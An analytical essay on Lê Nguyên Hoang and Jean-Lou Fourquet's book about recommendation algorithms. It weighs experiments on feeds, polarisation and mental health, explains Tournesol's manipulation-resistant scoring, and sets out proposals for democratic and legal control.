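# "La dictature des algorithmes" by Lê Nguyên Hoang and Jean-Lou Fourquet: its argument and its critics

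## The book, its authors and what recommendation AI does

*La dictature des algorithmes* (2024), by Lê Nguyên Hoang and Jean-Lou Fourquet, argues that the AI systems choosing what people see on social media already seriously harm individuals and democracies. Hoang and Fourquet want societies to bring those systems under democratic control.

Recommendation AI, which engineers also call a recommender system, is machine learning that selects and orders the posts or videos each user sees, as on YouTube's home page or Facebook's news feed. *Recommendation Algorithms, a Neglected Opportunity for Public Health* (Hoang, Faucon and El-Mhamdi, 2020) describes software that examines a platform's content and its users' activity, then arranges feeds and suggests content, accounts and groups. Each user gets a different selection, which makes these systems hard for outside researchers to study.

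The French publisher Tallandier released the 368-page paperback on 21 March 2024. The title means "the dictatorship of algorithms", and Tallandier promotes the book with the claim that a democratic digital transition is possible. In the publisher's account, dangerous algorithms have controlled human attention for a decade while the public looked elsewhere. Tallandier says recommendation AI has a single objective, to hold as much attention as possible for profit, and that the results include isolation, compulsive use, worse mental health, mass online harassment, political polarisation, information warfare and calls to hatred. It adds that multinationals or authoritarian states control these systems, which have gravely weakened democracies and human rights.

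Tallandier's claim that these consequences are now well identified is too strong, at least for polarisation. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a philosophical paper that takes the worry seriously, concedes that a causal link between recommendation and polarisation is hard to establish.

Hoang is a mathematician by training, with an engineering degree from the École Polytechnique and a doctorate in applied mathematics that he took in Montréal. He held a postdoctoral post at MIT, then worked on the security of AI algorithms at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne. In April 2012 he launched Science4All as a website where researchers would explain their work. Many friends promised articles but few delivered, he writes on his own page, *Lê Nguyên Hoang*, so he wrote most of it himself and later moved to video. According to Polytechnique Insights' profile *Lê Nguyên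 Hoang*, the YouTube channel has more than 220,000 subscribers, and he is co-founder and president of Tournesol, a non-profit project that recommends videos based on contributors' judgments. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024) set out Tournesol's scoring method in *Solidago* in September 2024. By then he was affiliated with the Tournesol Association and Calicarpa, both in Switzerland, and no longer with EPFL.

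Fourquet is a science communicator. He did not co-author *Solidago* or the two 2020 papers in which the argument took shape, so Hoang and his scientific co-authors were responsible for the argument's earlier development.

### The argument before 2024

Most of the book's diagnosis predates it. In 2019 Hoang and the computer scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi published *Le fabuleux chantier* ("the fabulous worksite"), which argued that automated information processing had spread too fast for anyone to anticipate its side effects. A leading example was recommendation, which they blamed for harms including addiction, hate speech, conspiracy theories, anti-vaccine propaganda and catalysing genocides. They also described the work of making such processing "robustly beneficial", a phrase Hoang reused as the name of a podcast on AI safety.

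The argument's most concrete example came in March 2020, when 39 French science YouTubers made a joint video urging people to keep their distance and stay at home as COVID-19 spread through France. At least 28 channels carried it, and it drew about half a million views. In *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms*, Hoang (2020) estimated that the video might have saved around ten lives, and that with ten million views it might have saved hundreds.

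The estimate is fragile, and Hoang tells readers to take it with "a huge grain of salt". It assumes that prudent behaviour cuts the number of people each patient infects from 2 to 0.8, that four in five viewers were already prudent, and that the video converted half of the rest. It then projects exponential growth over eight weeks. On those assumptions, half a million views produce 50,000 newly prudent people if each view is a different person, which is unlikely for a video on 28 channels. Hoang's main point doesn't depend on this number. He argues that plenty of good material on vaccines or climate change already exists, but that it lacks the large-scale promotion needed for people to see it.

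On YouTube, that second step depends heavily on the recommendation system. Hoang cites YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, who said in 2018 that 70% of views came from recommendations. Hoang roughly calculates that if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often, their total views would grow by 70%, because 70 of every 100 views would become 140 while the other 30 stayed the same. He leaves open whether knock-on effects would raise or lower that figure. Google (2021) later said only that recommendations drove more than half of all viewing, ahead of channel subscriptions and search, which would make the calculated gain smaller. Hoang also claims that YouTube could easily design the algorithm to give a particular video ten million views instead of half a million, but he reports no test of this.

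In the paper, Hoang also borrows the term "mute news" for important information that fails to reach a large audience, and suggests that it may be a bigger problem than fake news. This separates him from people who mainly want platforms to delete more, because deleting bad videos does nothing for mute news. Someone has to find good videos and promote them, which raises the difficult question of what "good" means. Hoang's criteria include reliability, importance, teaching value and the ability to arouse curiosity. He expects even science communicators to disagree about them, and thinks voting methods will probably be critical.

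The public health paper, which Hoang wrote with El-Mhamdi and Louis Faucon of EPFL, is the more optimistic of the two. Hoang and his colleagues complain that the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* presents recommendation AI as a menace and barely hints at the good it could do. One of their examples is an experiment on teenagers who read a brochure with a message about obesity. When the message stressed the social risks, 65% then picked the healthy snack, against 55% when it stressed the health risks. They argue that different audiences need different arguments, and that recommendation AI already matches messages to people. This extrapolation is plausible, but the experiment used a brochure rather than a feed, and it compared two messages for one age group without testing messages tailored to each person.

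Hoang's reason for ranking the problem so high is clearest in a talk abstract on the SICT Doctoral School's page *Lê Nguyên Hoang*. He argues that social justice, climate change and pandemics all require public awareness and good information, and that recommendation AI now plays a central role in how information flows. On this view, solving those problems depends on how well recommendation works, so anyone who agrees will want to fix it early, whatever else they care about.

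Judging by Tallandier's description, the 2024 book mostly adds politics. In 2020 Hoang wrote that the entity with the most control over the world's information was arguably no longer a human but YouTube's algorithm. In the 2024 description, the algorithms' owners, multinationals and authoritarian states, are behind them. Hoang's 2020 paper defended "expert-driven" recommendation, based on judgments from people whose email addresses tied them to universities, health agencies or similar institutions, while the book calls for more democratic algorithms. He had already called for voting methods in the paper and written that regulation would probably be critical, but the question of who should decide, which the paper covers in a late section, is central to the book.

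### How recommendation AI chooses

A large platform has far too many videos to score them all before a page loads, so its recommendation system usually starts by gathering perhaps a few hundred candidates. These come from sources such as the channels a user follows, videos similar to those the user watched recently, and videos that people with similar habits watched.

Next, a model uses past behaviour to predict how this user would react to each candidate, including whether they would click, how long they would watch and whether they would share it. Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021) lists clicks, watch time, survey answers, shares, likes and dislikes among the signals, and puts the total at more than 80 billion pieces of information a day. Most of these signals measure engagement, meaning user activity that a platform can count.

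The system then combines the predictions into one score. In the simplest version it multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

$$S(u,v) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(u,v)$$

Here $p_k(u,v)$ is the predicted reaction of type $k$ from user $u$ to video $v$, and $w_k$ is how much that reaction counts. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the top few. Whatever the user does next becomes new training data, and the cycle repeats. The data are biased because they mostly record reactions to videos the system selected, and a video that nobody saw has no recorded reactions.

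The model's predictions are a technical matter and can be right or wrong, but people at the company choose the weights that define its objective, and no amount of data can determine what that objective should be.

An invented example shows how much that choice matters. A user's screen has one free slot, and two videos could fill it. Each video's expected viewing time is the chance that the user clicks on it multiplied by the minutes watched after a click.

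| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes after a click | Expected minutes | Quality rating (0 to 1) | Expected minutes plus half the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 6% | 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.05 |

If the objective is viewing time alone, A gets the slot. If engineers add half of the quality rating to the score, B gets it, even though the user and every prediction about the user are the same. B ranks first once the weight on quality, *w*, exceeds 2/7 (about 0.29), because 0.6 + 0.9*w* is then larger than 0.8 + 0.2*w*.

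With this change, the platform gives up 0.2 expected minutes, a quarter of what A would have brought in. Over billions of slots, this matters to a company in the attention economy, the business of holding people's attention to sell advertising. Hoang expected this conflict with companies' wish to retain users. Someone must also supply the values 0.2 and 0.9, and Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Tournesol* to do this by turning contributors' comparisons between videos into scores.

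Tallandier says these systems have a single objective. Google says YouTube aims to find what viewers will be satisfied with, and that the company learned in 2011 that clicks were not enough. If survey answers substantially affect recommendations, "single objective" is an exaggeration. But Google's list of signals doesn't reveal their weights, and it would be just as accurate if survey answers counted for almost nothing. Satisfied viewers also come back and watch more advertising. Users have little say either way. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026), a paper on political equality online, points out that platforms do not ask people whether they mainly want engaging content or would prefer a different kind of recommendation.

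### Recommending, moderating and hosting

When people complain about "the algorithm", they often mean one of three things a platform does. Hosting is storing a video and delivering it to anyone who has the link. Moderating is enforcing the law and the platform's own rules. Recommending is choosing which users to show the video to. A platform can host a video for years without recommending it to anyone, so people can demand that it stop recommending a video without demanding that it delete the video.

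Moderation and recommendation overlap in practice. *Les algorithmes des plateformes*, a French explainer, defines moderation algorithms as those that look for plainly illegal or rule-breaking content. It notes that the platform may delete such content, cut off its advertising income or make it less visible by ranking it lower. Facebook learned from experience to use ranking this way, according to an interview with its product manager Tessa Lyons that Hoang cites. The company used to remove posts that broke its rules and leave the rest alone. Users learned to post the most extreme material that would stay just under the removal threshold, because it was the most likely to go viral. Facebook then began to recommend posts less as they approached the threshold, which removed the incentive to approach it.

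Hoang leans towards demoting videos rather than deleting them. When YouTube announced in June 2020 that it had removed 200,000 videos to fight medical misinformation, he worried that critics would see this as censorship and that the removals would feed the conspiracy theories they targeted. He also admits that researchers have not yet shown which approach works better. The censorship complaint still partly applies to demotion. If recommendations drive more than half of viewing, a video that is never recommended stays online but loses most of its potential audience.

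Posts also spread without recommendation when users reshare them to their own followers. *Democracy Needs Reach*, drawing on the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, calls this network propagation. Recommendation can also show a post to people who follow neither the original poster nor anyone who reshared it. The distinction matters when judging how far recommendation AI is to blame for the spread of misinformation. Hoang and colleagues themselves acknowledge that misinformation can spread widely outside networks that use it. They cite *Hold Up*, a French conspiracy documentary about COVID-19 that went viral on the video host Vimeo and raised more than €330,000 on two crowdfunding sites, although extracts also circulated on all sorts of social media. WhatsApp is a clearer example. Researchers found large amounts of junk news in its public groups, where members forward messages to one another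 and no ranking system picks what they read.

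## The argument that recommendation AI is already a major danger

The case against recommendation AI has four premises:

1. These systems strongly influence billions of people.
2. Companies build them to capture attention for profit.
3. They damage mental health, public debate and the safety of minorities.
4. The damage is large enough to put civilisation at risk.

Tallandier's description of the book contains a version of each, although it mentions weakened democracies and human rights rather than civilisation. In a 2026 column, *The addictive design of social media under fire from regulators*, Hoang goes further and writes of a "civilisational risk". The experiment he relies on most in the column appeared twenty months after the book, so the column shows how he defends the argument now rather than what the book relied on.

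### Influence on billions of people

That experiment took place on X, formerly Twitter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) published it in *Science* on 27 November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Affective polarisation is how much people dislike supporters of the opposing political side. The researchers didn't need X's permission, because American volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it.

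*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, an earlier version from 2024, describes the design in detail. A language model checked every political post for eight features, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and biased treatment of politicised facts. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Nobody's feed changed for the first three days. Over the next seven, some participants had to scroll much further to reach hostile posts, others got about eleven extra ones a day, and two control groups kept their ordinary feeds. 1,256 people completed the study.

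Participants rated people from the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 points warmer than their control group's (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more gave ratings 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). The data are therefore about as compatible with almost no effect as with one twice the estimated size. Three quarters of participants said they had noticed nothing, which leads Hoang to compare the reordering to a subliminal technique.

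He also stresses the estimate by Piccardi's team that the shift was comparable to three years of attitude change in the United States. Equating 2.11 points with three years implies that Americans' feelings have been worsening by about 0.7 points a year. It doesn't mean that one week of reordering had the full effect of three years of politics. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022), which Piccardi's team cite for the convention, reported a much larger effect. Democrats and Republicans who had never met discussed their idea of a perfect day on a video call, and the calls reduced dislike enough to reverse two decades of increase, but the effect had decayed three months later. Piccardi's team took their final measurements the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long their effect would have lasted,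 although a platform that adopted the new ranking could keep applying it.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that a two-point shift may look small but is meaningful in polarisation research. That seems right for such a light intervention. But the experiment compared altered feeds with X's ordinary feed, so it measures how changing the ranking could affect polarisation and leaves open how much X's own ranking had already affected it.

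The other experiment Hoang cites is older and far larger. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from the feeds of some randomly chosen users and some negative posts from the feeds of others. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *PNAS* as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The experiment covered 689,003 people, and each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on a given viewing, depending on the user. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The journal's editor-in-chief later published an expression of concern because Facebook may not have fully followed the principles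 of informed consent.

Hoang writes that removing emotional content also reduced users' activity by "approximately 5 standard deviations". This is wrong, because a drop of that size would leave the average treated user less active than practically every untreated one. Kramer and colleagues found that people wrote 96.7% as many words as the control group when positive posts were removed and 99.7% as many when negative posts were. The 5 resembles the paper's test statistics, 4.78 for positive posts and 7.22 for negative ones. These measure how confidently the researchers can rule out chance, not the size of the drop, which was smaller for negative posts despite the larger statistic.

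An effect size is the difference between two groups measured against how much individuals vary. A test statistic also depends on how many people took part. For two equal groups of $n$ people whose averages differ by $d$ standard deviations, it is roughly

$$z \approx d\sqrt{n/2}$$

The Facebook experiment had about 155,000 people in each condition, and the effect on positive words was $d = 0.02$. The formula gives a t-statistic of 5.6, close to the 5.63 in the paper. With 500 people in each group, the same effect would give 0.3, which is indistinguishable from noise. Pew Research Center (2014) noted when the study came out that even tiny differences pass the usual significance tests with a sample that large.

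Other large experiments complicate the premise. Academics working with Meta changed Facebook and Instagram feeds during the 2020 US election and published the results in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Removing reshares or showing fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't measurably change attitudes either. Critics later objected that Facebook had changed its ranking during the study, so the comparison group was not seeing the usual feed.

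Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a different explanation for those null results. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who started on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect.

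The researchers think the asymmetry arises partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is turned off. If so, the Meta experiments tested the wrong change, since nearly everyone in them had already spent years with an algorithmic feed. The explanation is good, but the evidence for it is weaker than the total sample size suggests. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen a setting that three quarters of X users in the study did not use. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party loyalty.

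Together, the experiments support the claim that recommendation systems influence users, including in ways users don't notice. "Strong" describes the reach of these systems better than it describes any effect researchers have measured on an individual.

### Attention as the objective

Few people dispute that platforms make money by holding attention. Hoang values this market at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. In the 2014 paper, Facebook researcher Kramer and his colleagues explain that Facebook continually tests its ranking algorithm to show viewers the content they will find most relevant and engaging, and describe the emotion experiment as one of those tests. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations.

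Tallandier's claim of a single objective is harder to defend. In September 2021, YouTube described surveys in which viewers give a video one to five stars. It counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time", and because most viewers never fill in a survey, it trains a model to predict their answers. It also pays people to rate whether news and informational videos are reliable, promotes those that score well and demotes misleading ones. Its stated goal was to keep recommended views of borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules, below 0.5% of all views.

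If that account is accurate, attention is not YouTube's only objective, though the company could have commercial reasons for all of this. When YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, which Google presents as a sacrifice for users' benefit. But minutes watched may be worth more to an advertising business than clicks that people regret. Google also reports that demoting racy and tabloid-style videos increased watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline content. YouTube's statement gives no example of the company knowingly giving up profit for quality over several years, which would be more convincing. YouTube may also have changed its ranking since 2021.

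Hoang expects the profit motive to produce feeds full of extreme emotion, both positive and negative. The evidence is mixed. On X, Piccardi and colleagues found that users liked and reposted political posts more than other posts, but liked hostile political posts less often than milder ones (4.6% against 5.2% of posts viewed). An algorithm optimised for those reactions would promote political posts, but would give hostile ones no extra boost. Earlier field research found that toxic content increases engagement, so the effect may depend on the platform and on what researchers count as toxic.

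Hoang also says that companies have "over-optimised" recommendation AI to capture users. The best evidence against this is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. On average, these cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, as one would expect if the companies had already tuned their feeds for time. On X they added 0.32 minutes, so academics using a browser extension held users' attention slightly better than X did, at least on desktop computers. This suggests that a company can prioritise attention above all else without being especially good at capturing it.

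### Harm to public debate, mental health and minorities

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge is also the most thorough trial so far of whether different feeds would make politics less bitter. It ran for six months around the 2024 US presidential election, with 9,386 participants. Some rankings promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value. A third approach added posts from 95 credible news organisations.

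Averaged over all five, the new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. A randomly chosen treated participant would be less polarised than a randomly chosen untreated one about 51 times in 100. On the thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues put the long-run widening of this gap in the United States at 0.6 points a year, so the reduction offsets about two and a half years of it. General trust in other people also rose. Support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side and well-being did not change significantly, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

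So ordinary feeds are somewhat more polarising than they need to be, which is a weaker claim than saying that they caused polarisation. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence for the popular theory that algorithms seal people inside filter bubbles, and researchers at UCLouvain, a Belgian university, found that among young people these bubbles are weaker than the theory suggests. However, Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm does change the news people get, by promoting conservative content and demoting posts by traditional media.

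Hoang offers several kinds of evidence on mental health, some stronger than others. The weakest is that anxiety and depression rose among young people as social media spread around 2012, because many other things changed over the same years. He also cites a British survey in which nearly half of young people said they would rather have grown up without the internet, but the internet is much more than recommendation AI.

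Internal documents are better evidence on a narrower point. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen exposed the Facebook Files, which Hoang considers extremely damning about the mental health of young girls. On the best-known slide, which the *Wall Street Journal* published, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure was self-reported and covered only girls who already had such issues. The slide is strong evidence that the company knew of a possible harm, but it can't separate the effect of recommendations from that of friends' photographs or like counts.

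Trials can make that separation, and so far they offer little support for lasting harm from ranking. In the X experiment, Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt while they scrolled. On a 100-point scale, anger fell by about 5 points among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more, but neither change was detectable in the survey after the experiment. Neither the six-month trial nor the X feed experiment found an effect on well-being. In the 2014 Facebook experiment, people who saw fewer happy posts became slightly more negative, which is evidence against the common explanation that other people's happy posts make users miserable by comparison. But all three recent trials recruited adults from survey panels, so they can't rule out serious harm to a vulnerable fifteen-year-old, the case that worries Hoang most. He also cites randomised trials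 and natural experiments on social media use, but cutting back on an app removes far more than its recommendations.

The gravest accusation concerns the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. Hoang writes that the UN and Amnesty International accused Facebook of knowingly contributing to genocide by massively amplifying calls for murder. Amnesty did conclude in September 2022 that Facebook's systems had promoted violence against the Rohingya and that Meta owed them reparations. The UN's fact-finding mission was more guarded in 2018. It called Facebook's response slow and ineffective, but said that the extent to which posts had led to real-world violence still needed independent investigation.

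Hatred could also spread through reshares, so it is uncertain how much the ranking system added, and no trial will settle this. But an average effect on Americans using desktop computers is a poor guide to what amplification does in a country where an army is already attacking a minority. Of everything in Hoang's column, this is the case where a feed's small influence could plausibly have had terrible consequences. Dismissing it because the thermometer studies found effects of only a point or two would be a mistake.

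### From small effects to a civilisational risk

The obvious way to get from these findings to the fourth premise is to argue that small effects add up across many users. Kramer and colleagues themselves conceded that their effects were small, but calculated that even the smallest, 0.001 standard deviations, would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

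An invented example illustrates this reasoning. Suppose hostility towards some group follows a bell curve, and only the 2.28% of people more than two standard deviations above the average are dangerous. If a feed pushes everyone up by 0.02 standard deviations, the share becomes 2.39%. Among the 3 billion users Hoang mentions, the increase is more than 3 million dangerous people, even though no individual would notice the effect.

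The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the most hostile people move as much as everyone else, that the shift lasts, and that hostile feelings lead to dangerous acts. In a sample of 1,256, the most hostile 2.28% are 29 people, far too few to check whether they moved. Researchers who have looked for a link between hostile feelings and dangerous acts have mostly not found one. The conversations that Santoro and Broockman arranged greatly reduced dislike of the other party but hardly changed attitudes relevant to democratic accountability, such as support for democratic norms. Scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation erodes those norms.

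Three million extra dangerous people spread across the world would be a disaster for their victims, but most societies could survive it. To threaten civilisation, the harms from recommendation AI would have to build on one another or disable the institutions that normally correct them. Hoang's evidence for this is the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election after interference on TikTok, along with worldwide trends in war deaths and liberal democracy since about 2012. The Romanian case shows that manipulating a feed can contribute to a constitutional crisis, but it does not establish how many votes the manipulation changed. The worldwide trends have the same weakness as the trend in teenage anxiety, and many causes of war predate TikTok.

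Hoang could make a better argument, that the experiments are the wrong way to measure the danger. Each changes the feeds of a small share of a platform's users while the rest of society stays the same. If a platform changed its ranking for everybody, politicians and journalists would start writing for the new ranking, and less hostile users would share less hostile posts. Stray and colleagues expect both effects to make the total larger than what they measured, and note that they couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media. This argument is plausible, and it applies just as much to harm that has built up over fifteen years. It also means that nobody has measured the part of the danger that would justify the word "civilisational". Hoang blames the platforms' secrecy for much of the missing evidence, and whether that should shift the burden of proof is a separate dispute.

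In his 2020 argument about mute news, Hoang holds that a feed that buries good information is dangerous even if it harms nobody's mood. One arm of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge came close to testing this. For several months, up to 15% of participants' feeds was news from credible sources, matched to their interests. Their affective polarisation fell by 0.044 standard deviations, the largest reduction among the five interventions, but they did no better than the control group on questions about the news.

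## Democratic control of recommendation: the proposal and its difficulties

"Democratic control" could mean several arrangements in which companies no longer choose a feed's objective alone. Elected governments could pass rules for recommendation AI and have regulators enforce them. Each user could choose a recommender, much as people choose a newspaper. Or citizens could judge together which videos deserve promotion, and feeds would follow their judgment. These arrangements can conflict. Someone who wants a feed full of political outrage would get it if users choose, but a regulator might restrict it, and citizens judging together would probably rank its videos low.

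Tallandier's description of the 2024 book calls for more democratic algorithms, a goal that fits several approaches. Hoang's scientific papers defend collective judgment. In his 2026 column, he also backs regulators and urges heavy investment in "sovereign alternatives" that meet democratic standards, such as Tournesol and Mastodon, a social network that no single company runs. He says little about letting each user choose a recommender, which a member of France's digital council proposed the month the book came out.

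Collective judgment is also less populist than it sounds, because it is closer to returning power to institutions than to putting every video to a popular vote. In *Tournesol*, Hoang and his co-authors hope to strengthen "intermediate bodies" such as lawmakers, journalists, teachers and health officials, who used to decide which messages to amplify but lack the tools to do it online.

### From comparisons to a public score

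A Tournesol contributor picks two YouTube videos and moves a slider to show which one should be recommended more widely, and by how much. The founders preferred comparisons to star ratings because people use star scales differently. With stars, a mathematics video reviewed only by very rigorous people could get a lower reliability rating than a sloppy video reviewed by easygoing people.

By default, contributors judge only whether a video should be "largely recommended". They can also use nine optional criteria, including reliability, importance, clarity, encouraging better habits and being entertaining. The founders expect most people to judge by the names of these criteria without reading their definitions.

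Since September 2023, Solidago has turned the comparisons into scores in six steps:

1. It gives each contributor a trust score from 0 to 1. A verified email address at a domain where mass-producing fake accounts would be hard, such as the World Health Organization's, earns a 1. Contributors can also vouch for one another, which passes on part of their trust.
2. It converts trust into voting rights for each video. People without trust still get a small vote, up to a collective limit. A private judgment counts half as much as a public one, because outsiders can't audit it.
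3. For each contributor, it finds the scores that best fit that person's comparisons, and estimates how uncertain they are. Someone who strongly prefers A to B and slightly prefers B to C ends up with A well above B, and B just above C.
4. It puts everyone's scores on a common scale, using videos that several people have judged. The 100 most active contributors with a trust score of at least 0.1 set the reference scale.
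5. It combines the contributors' scores for each video into one, limiting how far any single vote can move the result.
6. It converts the result to a number between −100 and 100 and displays it.

Step 5 matters most for security. Leaving aside uncertainty, and treating high and low votes alike, the combined score is the number $m$ that minimises

$$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_u w_u\,|m - x_u|$$

Here $x_u$ is contributor $u$'s score, $w_u$ is their voting right, and $L$ sets how much influence a vote has. Suppose three contributors score a video at 2 and an attacker scores it at 100. The mean is 26.5, but with equal votes of 1 and $L = 1$, the formula gives 2, the same as without the attacker.

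It works because every vote pulls the result towards its own score with the same force, however far away that score is, so voting 100 achieves no more than voting 3. The first term pulls the result back towards zero, more strongly the further it moves away. If the attacker votes alone, the two forces balance at 1.

| Contributors' scores | Mean | Resistant score (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
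| 2, 2, 2, 100 | 26.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 10, 10, 10, 100 | 32.5 | 4 |

This protection also limits honest voters. Three honest people who agree on 10 can raise the video's score only to 3, because that is the most three votes can do. In this case the attacker does raise the score, but only by 1, the maximum effect of a full vote when $L = 1$.

Tournesol sets $L$ at 0.1, which is much stricter. The three 2s and the 100 would then give 0.4, or 0.3 without the attacker, so a video needs many supporters to score highly. In simulations, Hoang and colleagues found that looser limits gave more accurate scores when most contributors were trustworthy.

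The formula above gives roughly the median opinion. Tournesol aims lower, near the 20th percentile, to favour videos that almost everyone likes over videos that half the community loves and half hates. If six out of ten contributors score a video at 3 and four score it at −3, the median is 3 but the 20th percentile is −3. As printed, the formula in the Solidago paper has the weights reversed and would give the 80th percentile, presumably because of a misprint, since Hoang and colleagues say that the setting favours consensus.

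### Who votes, and who would watch

In September 2024, Hoang and colleagues counted more than 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons on Tournesol. That is about 19 comparisons per user in total, which is tiny compared with the data YouTube collects every day.

Ten thousand volunteers who enjoy comparing videos aren't representative of any public. The founders conceded in 2021 that the email check "excludes most potential contributors". Vouching brings in more people, as does giving a small vote to people without trust, which users had demanded. But the group is still not representative, because people vouch for people they know and the most active contributors set the scale for everyone else. Choosing contributors at random and paying them, as courts do with jurors, would answer the objection better but cost much more.

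The defences against fake accounts are more impressive. On each video, Tournesol allows contributors without trust a combined two votes plus a tenth of the trusted contributors' total. If ten fully trusted people have publicly judged a video and a thousand fake accounts then judge it too, the fakes share three votes, or 0.003 each. If no trusted person has judged the video, the fakes share two votes and can't raise its score above 0.2, which the site would display as about 20 out of 100. A dishonest contributor who vouches for fakes can add at most four times their own trust to the system, however many fakes they create.

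Real people acting on orders are harder to guard against than fake accounts. A ministry with thousands of employees has thousands of genuine email addresses at one domain, so a check for fake accounts would pass them all. In 2021 Tournesol managed its list of trusted domains by hand, so whoever keeps that list has real power. The founders accept that no algorithm can protect against a majority of malicious sources, and on a site with 10,000 active users a government could assemble a majority on the videos it cared about.

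The 20th-percentile setting also addresses the worry that majority taste would override everyone else's, since a majority can't promote a video that more than a fifth of voters detest. But it gives that minority something like a veto. An investigation into a political party could score badly because the party's supporters dislike it. This could worsen the problem of mute news that concerns Hoang, because some of the most important information is unwelcome to a large minority.

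It's also unclear whether people would use a feed built on considered judgment. Hoang and colleagues report that several active users welcomed the new scoring system, but they collected no systematic feedback. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which provides only indirect evidence, people used the altered feeds about as much as unaltered ones but liked them slightly less.

Tournesol's global score is also the same for everyone, so it can't personalize a feed by itself. The founders see the database more as training data for other algorithms. A platform that used it would still have to estimate scores for the videos that no contributor has judged, which is nearly all of them. Speed is another difficulty. Hoang and colleagues cite research on X's Community Notes, where users vote on notes that add context to posts. It found that the notes appeared too slowly to reduce the spread of misinformation.

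### Letting users choose

If no single group can claim to represent everyone, one solution is to have many groups. Anne Alombert, a philosopher at Université Paris 8 and a member of the Conseil national du numérique, the French digital council, made this case in a March 2024 paper for the council, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*. She cites Tournesol as proof that "citizen recommendation" can work, then imagines parties, newspapers, universities and amateur groups each running a recommender with declared criteria. Users could pick a recommender as readers pick *Le Figaro* or *L'Humanité*, or switch between recommenders.

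Her second proposal is to "unbundle" social networks. The law would require platforms such as TikTok, Facebook and X to let outside services recommend content, possibly in return for payment. She cites France Télécom as a precedent, because regulators forced it to open its copper telephone lines to competitors. Alombert accepts that new recommenders could be as toxic as the old ones. She also wants governments to penalise business models that exploit users' attention and data, and to support non-profit alternatives.

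Letting users choose their recommender avoids the need to agree on what "good" means. But most people in Gauthier and colleagues' study had stayed with X's algorithmic feed, so many users may never choose. Those who do could pick a recommender that favours their side. Readers of partisan newspapers already do this, but Alombert replies that they at least know whose selection they are reading.

### The legal route

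Platforms have little commercial reason to hand over control of ranking, so most of the proposal depends on the law. Hoang wrote in his column that recommendation AI had received more legal scrutiny in two weeks of early 2026 than in the previous two decades.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that makes very large platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommendation system. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the fine could reach 6% of global turnover at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. That would be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion ByteDance reportedly hoped to make in 2025. TikTok called the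 findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

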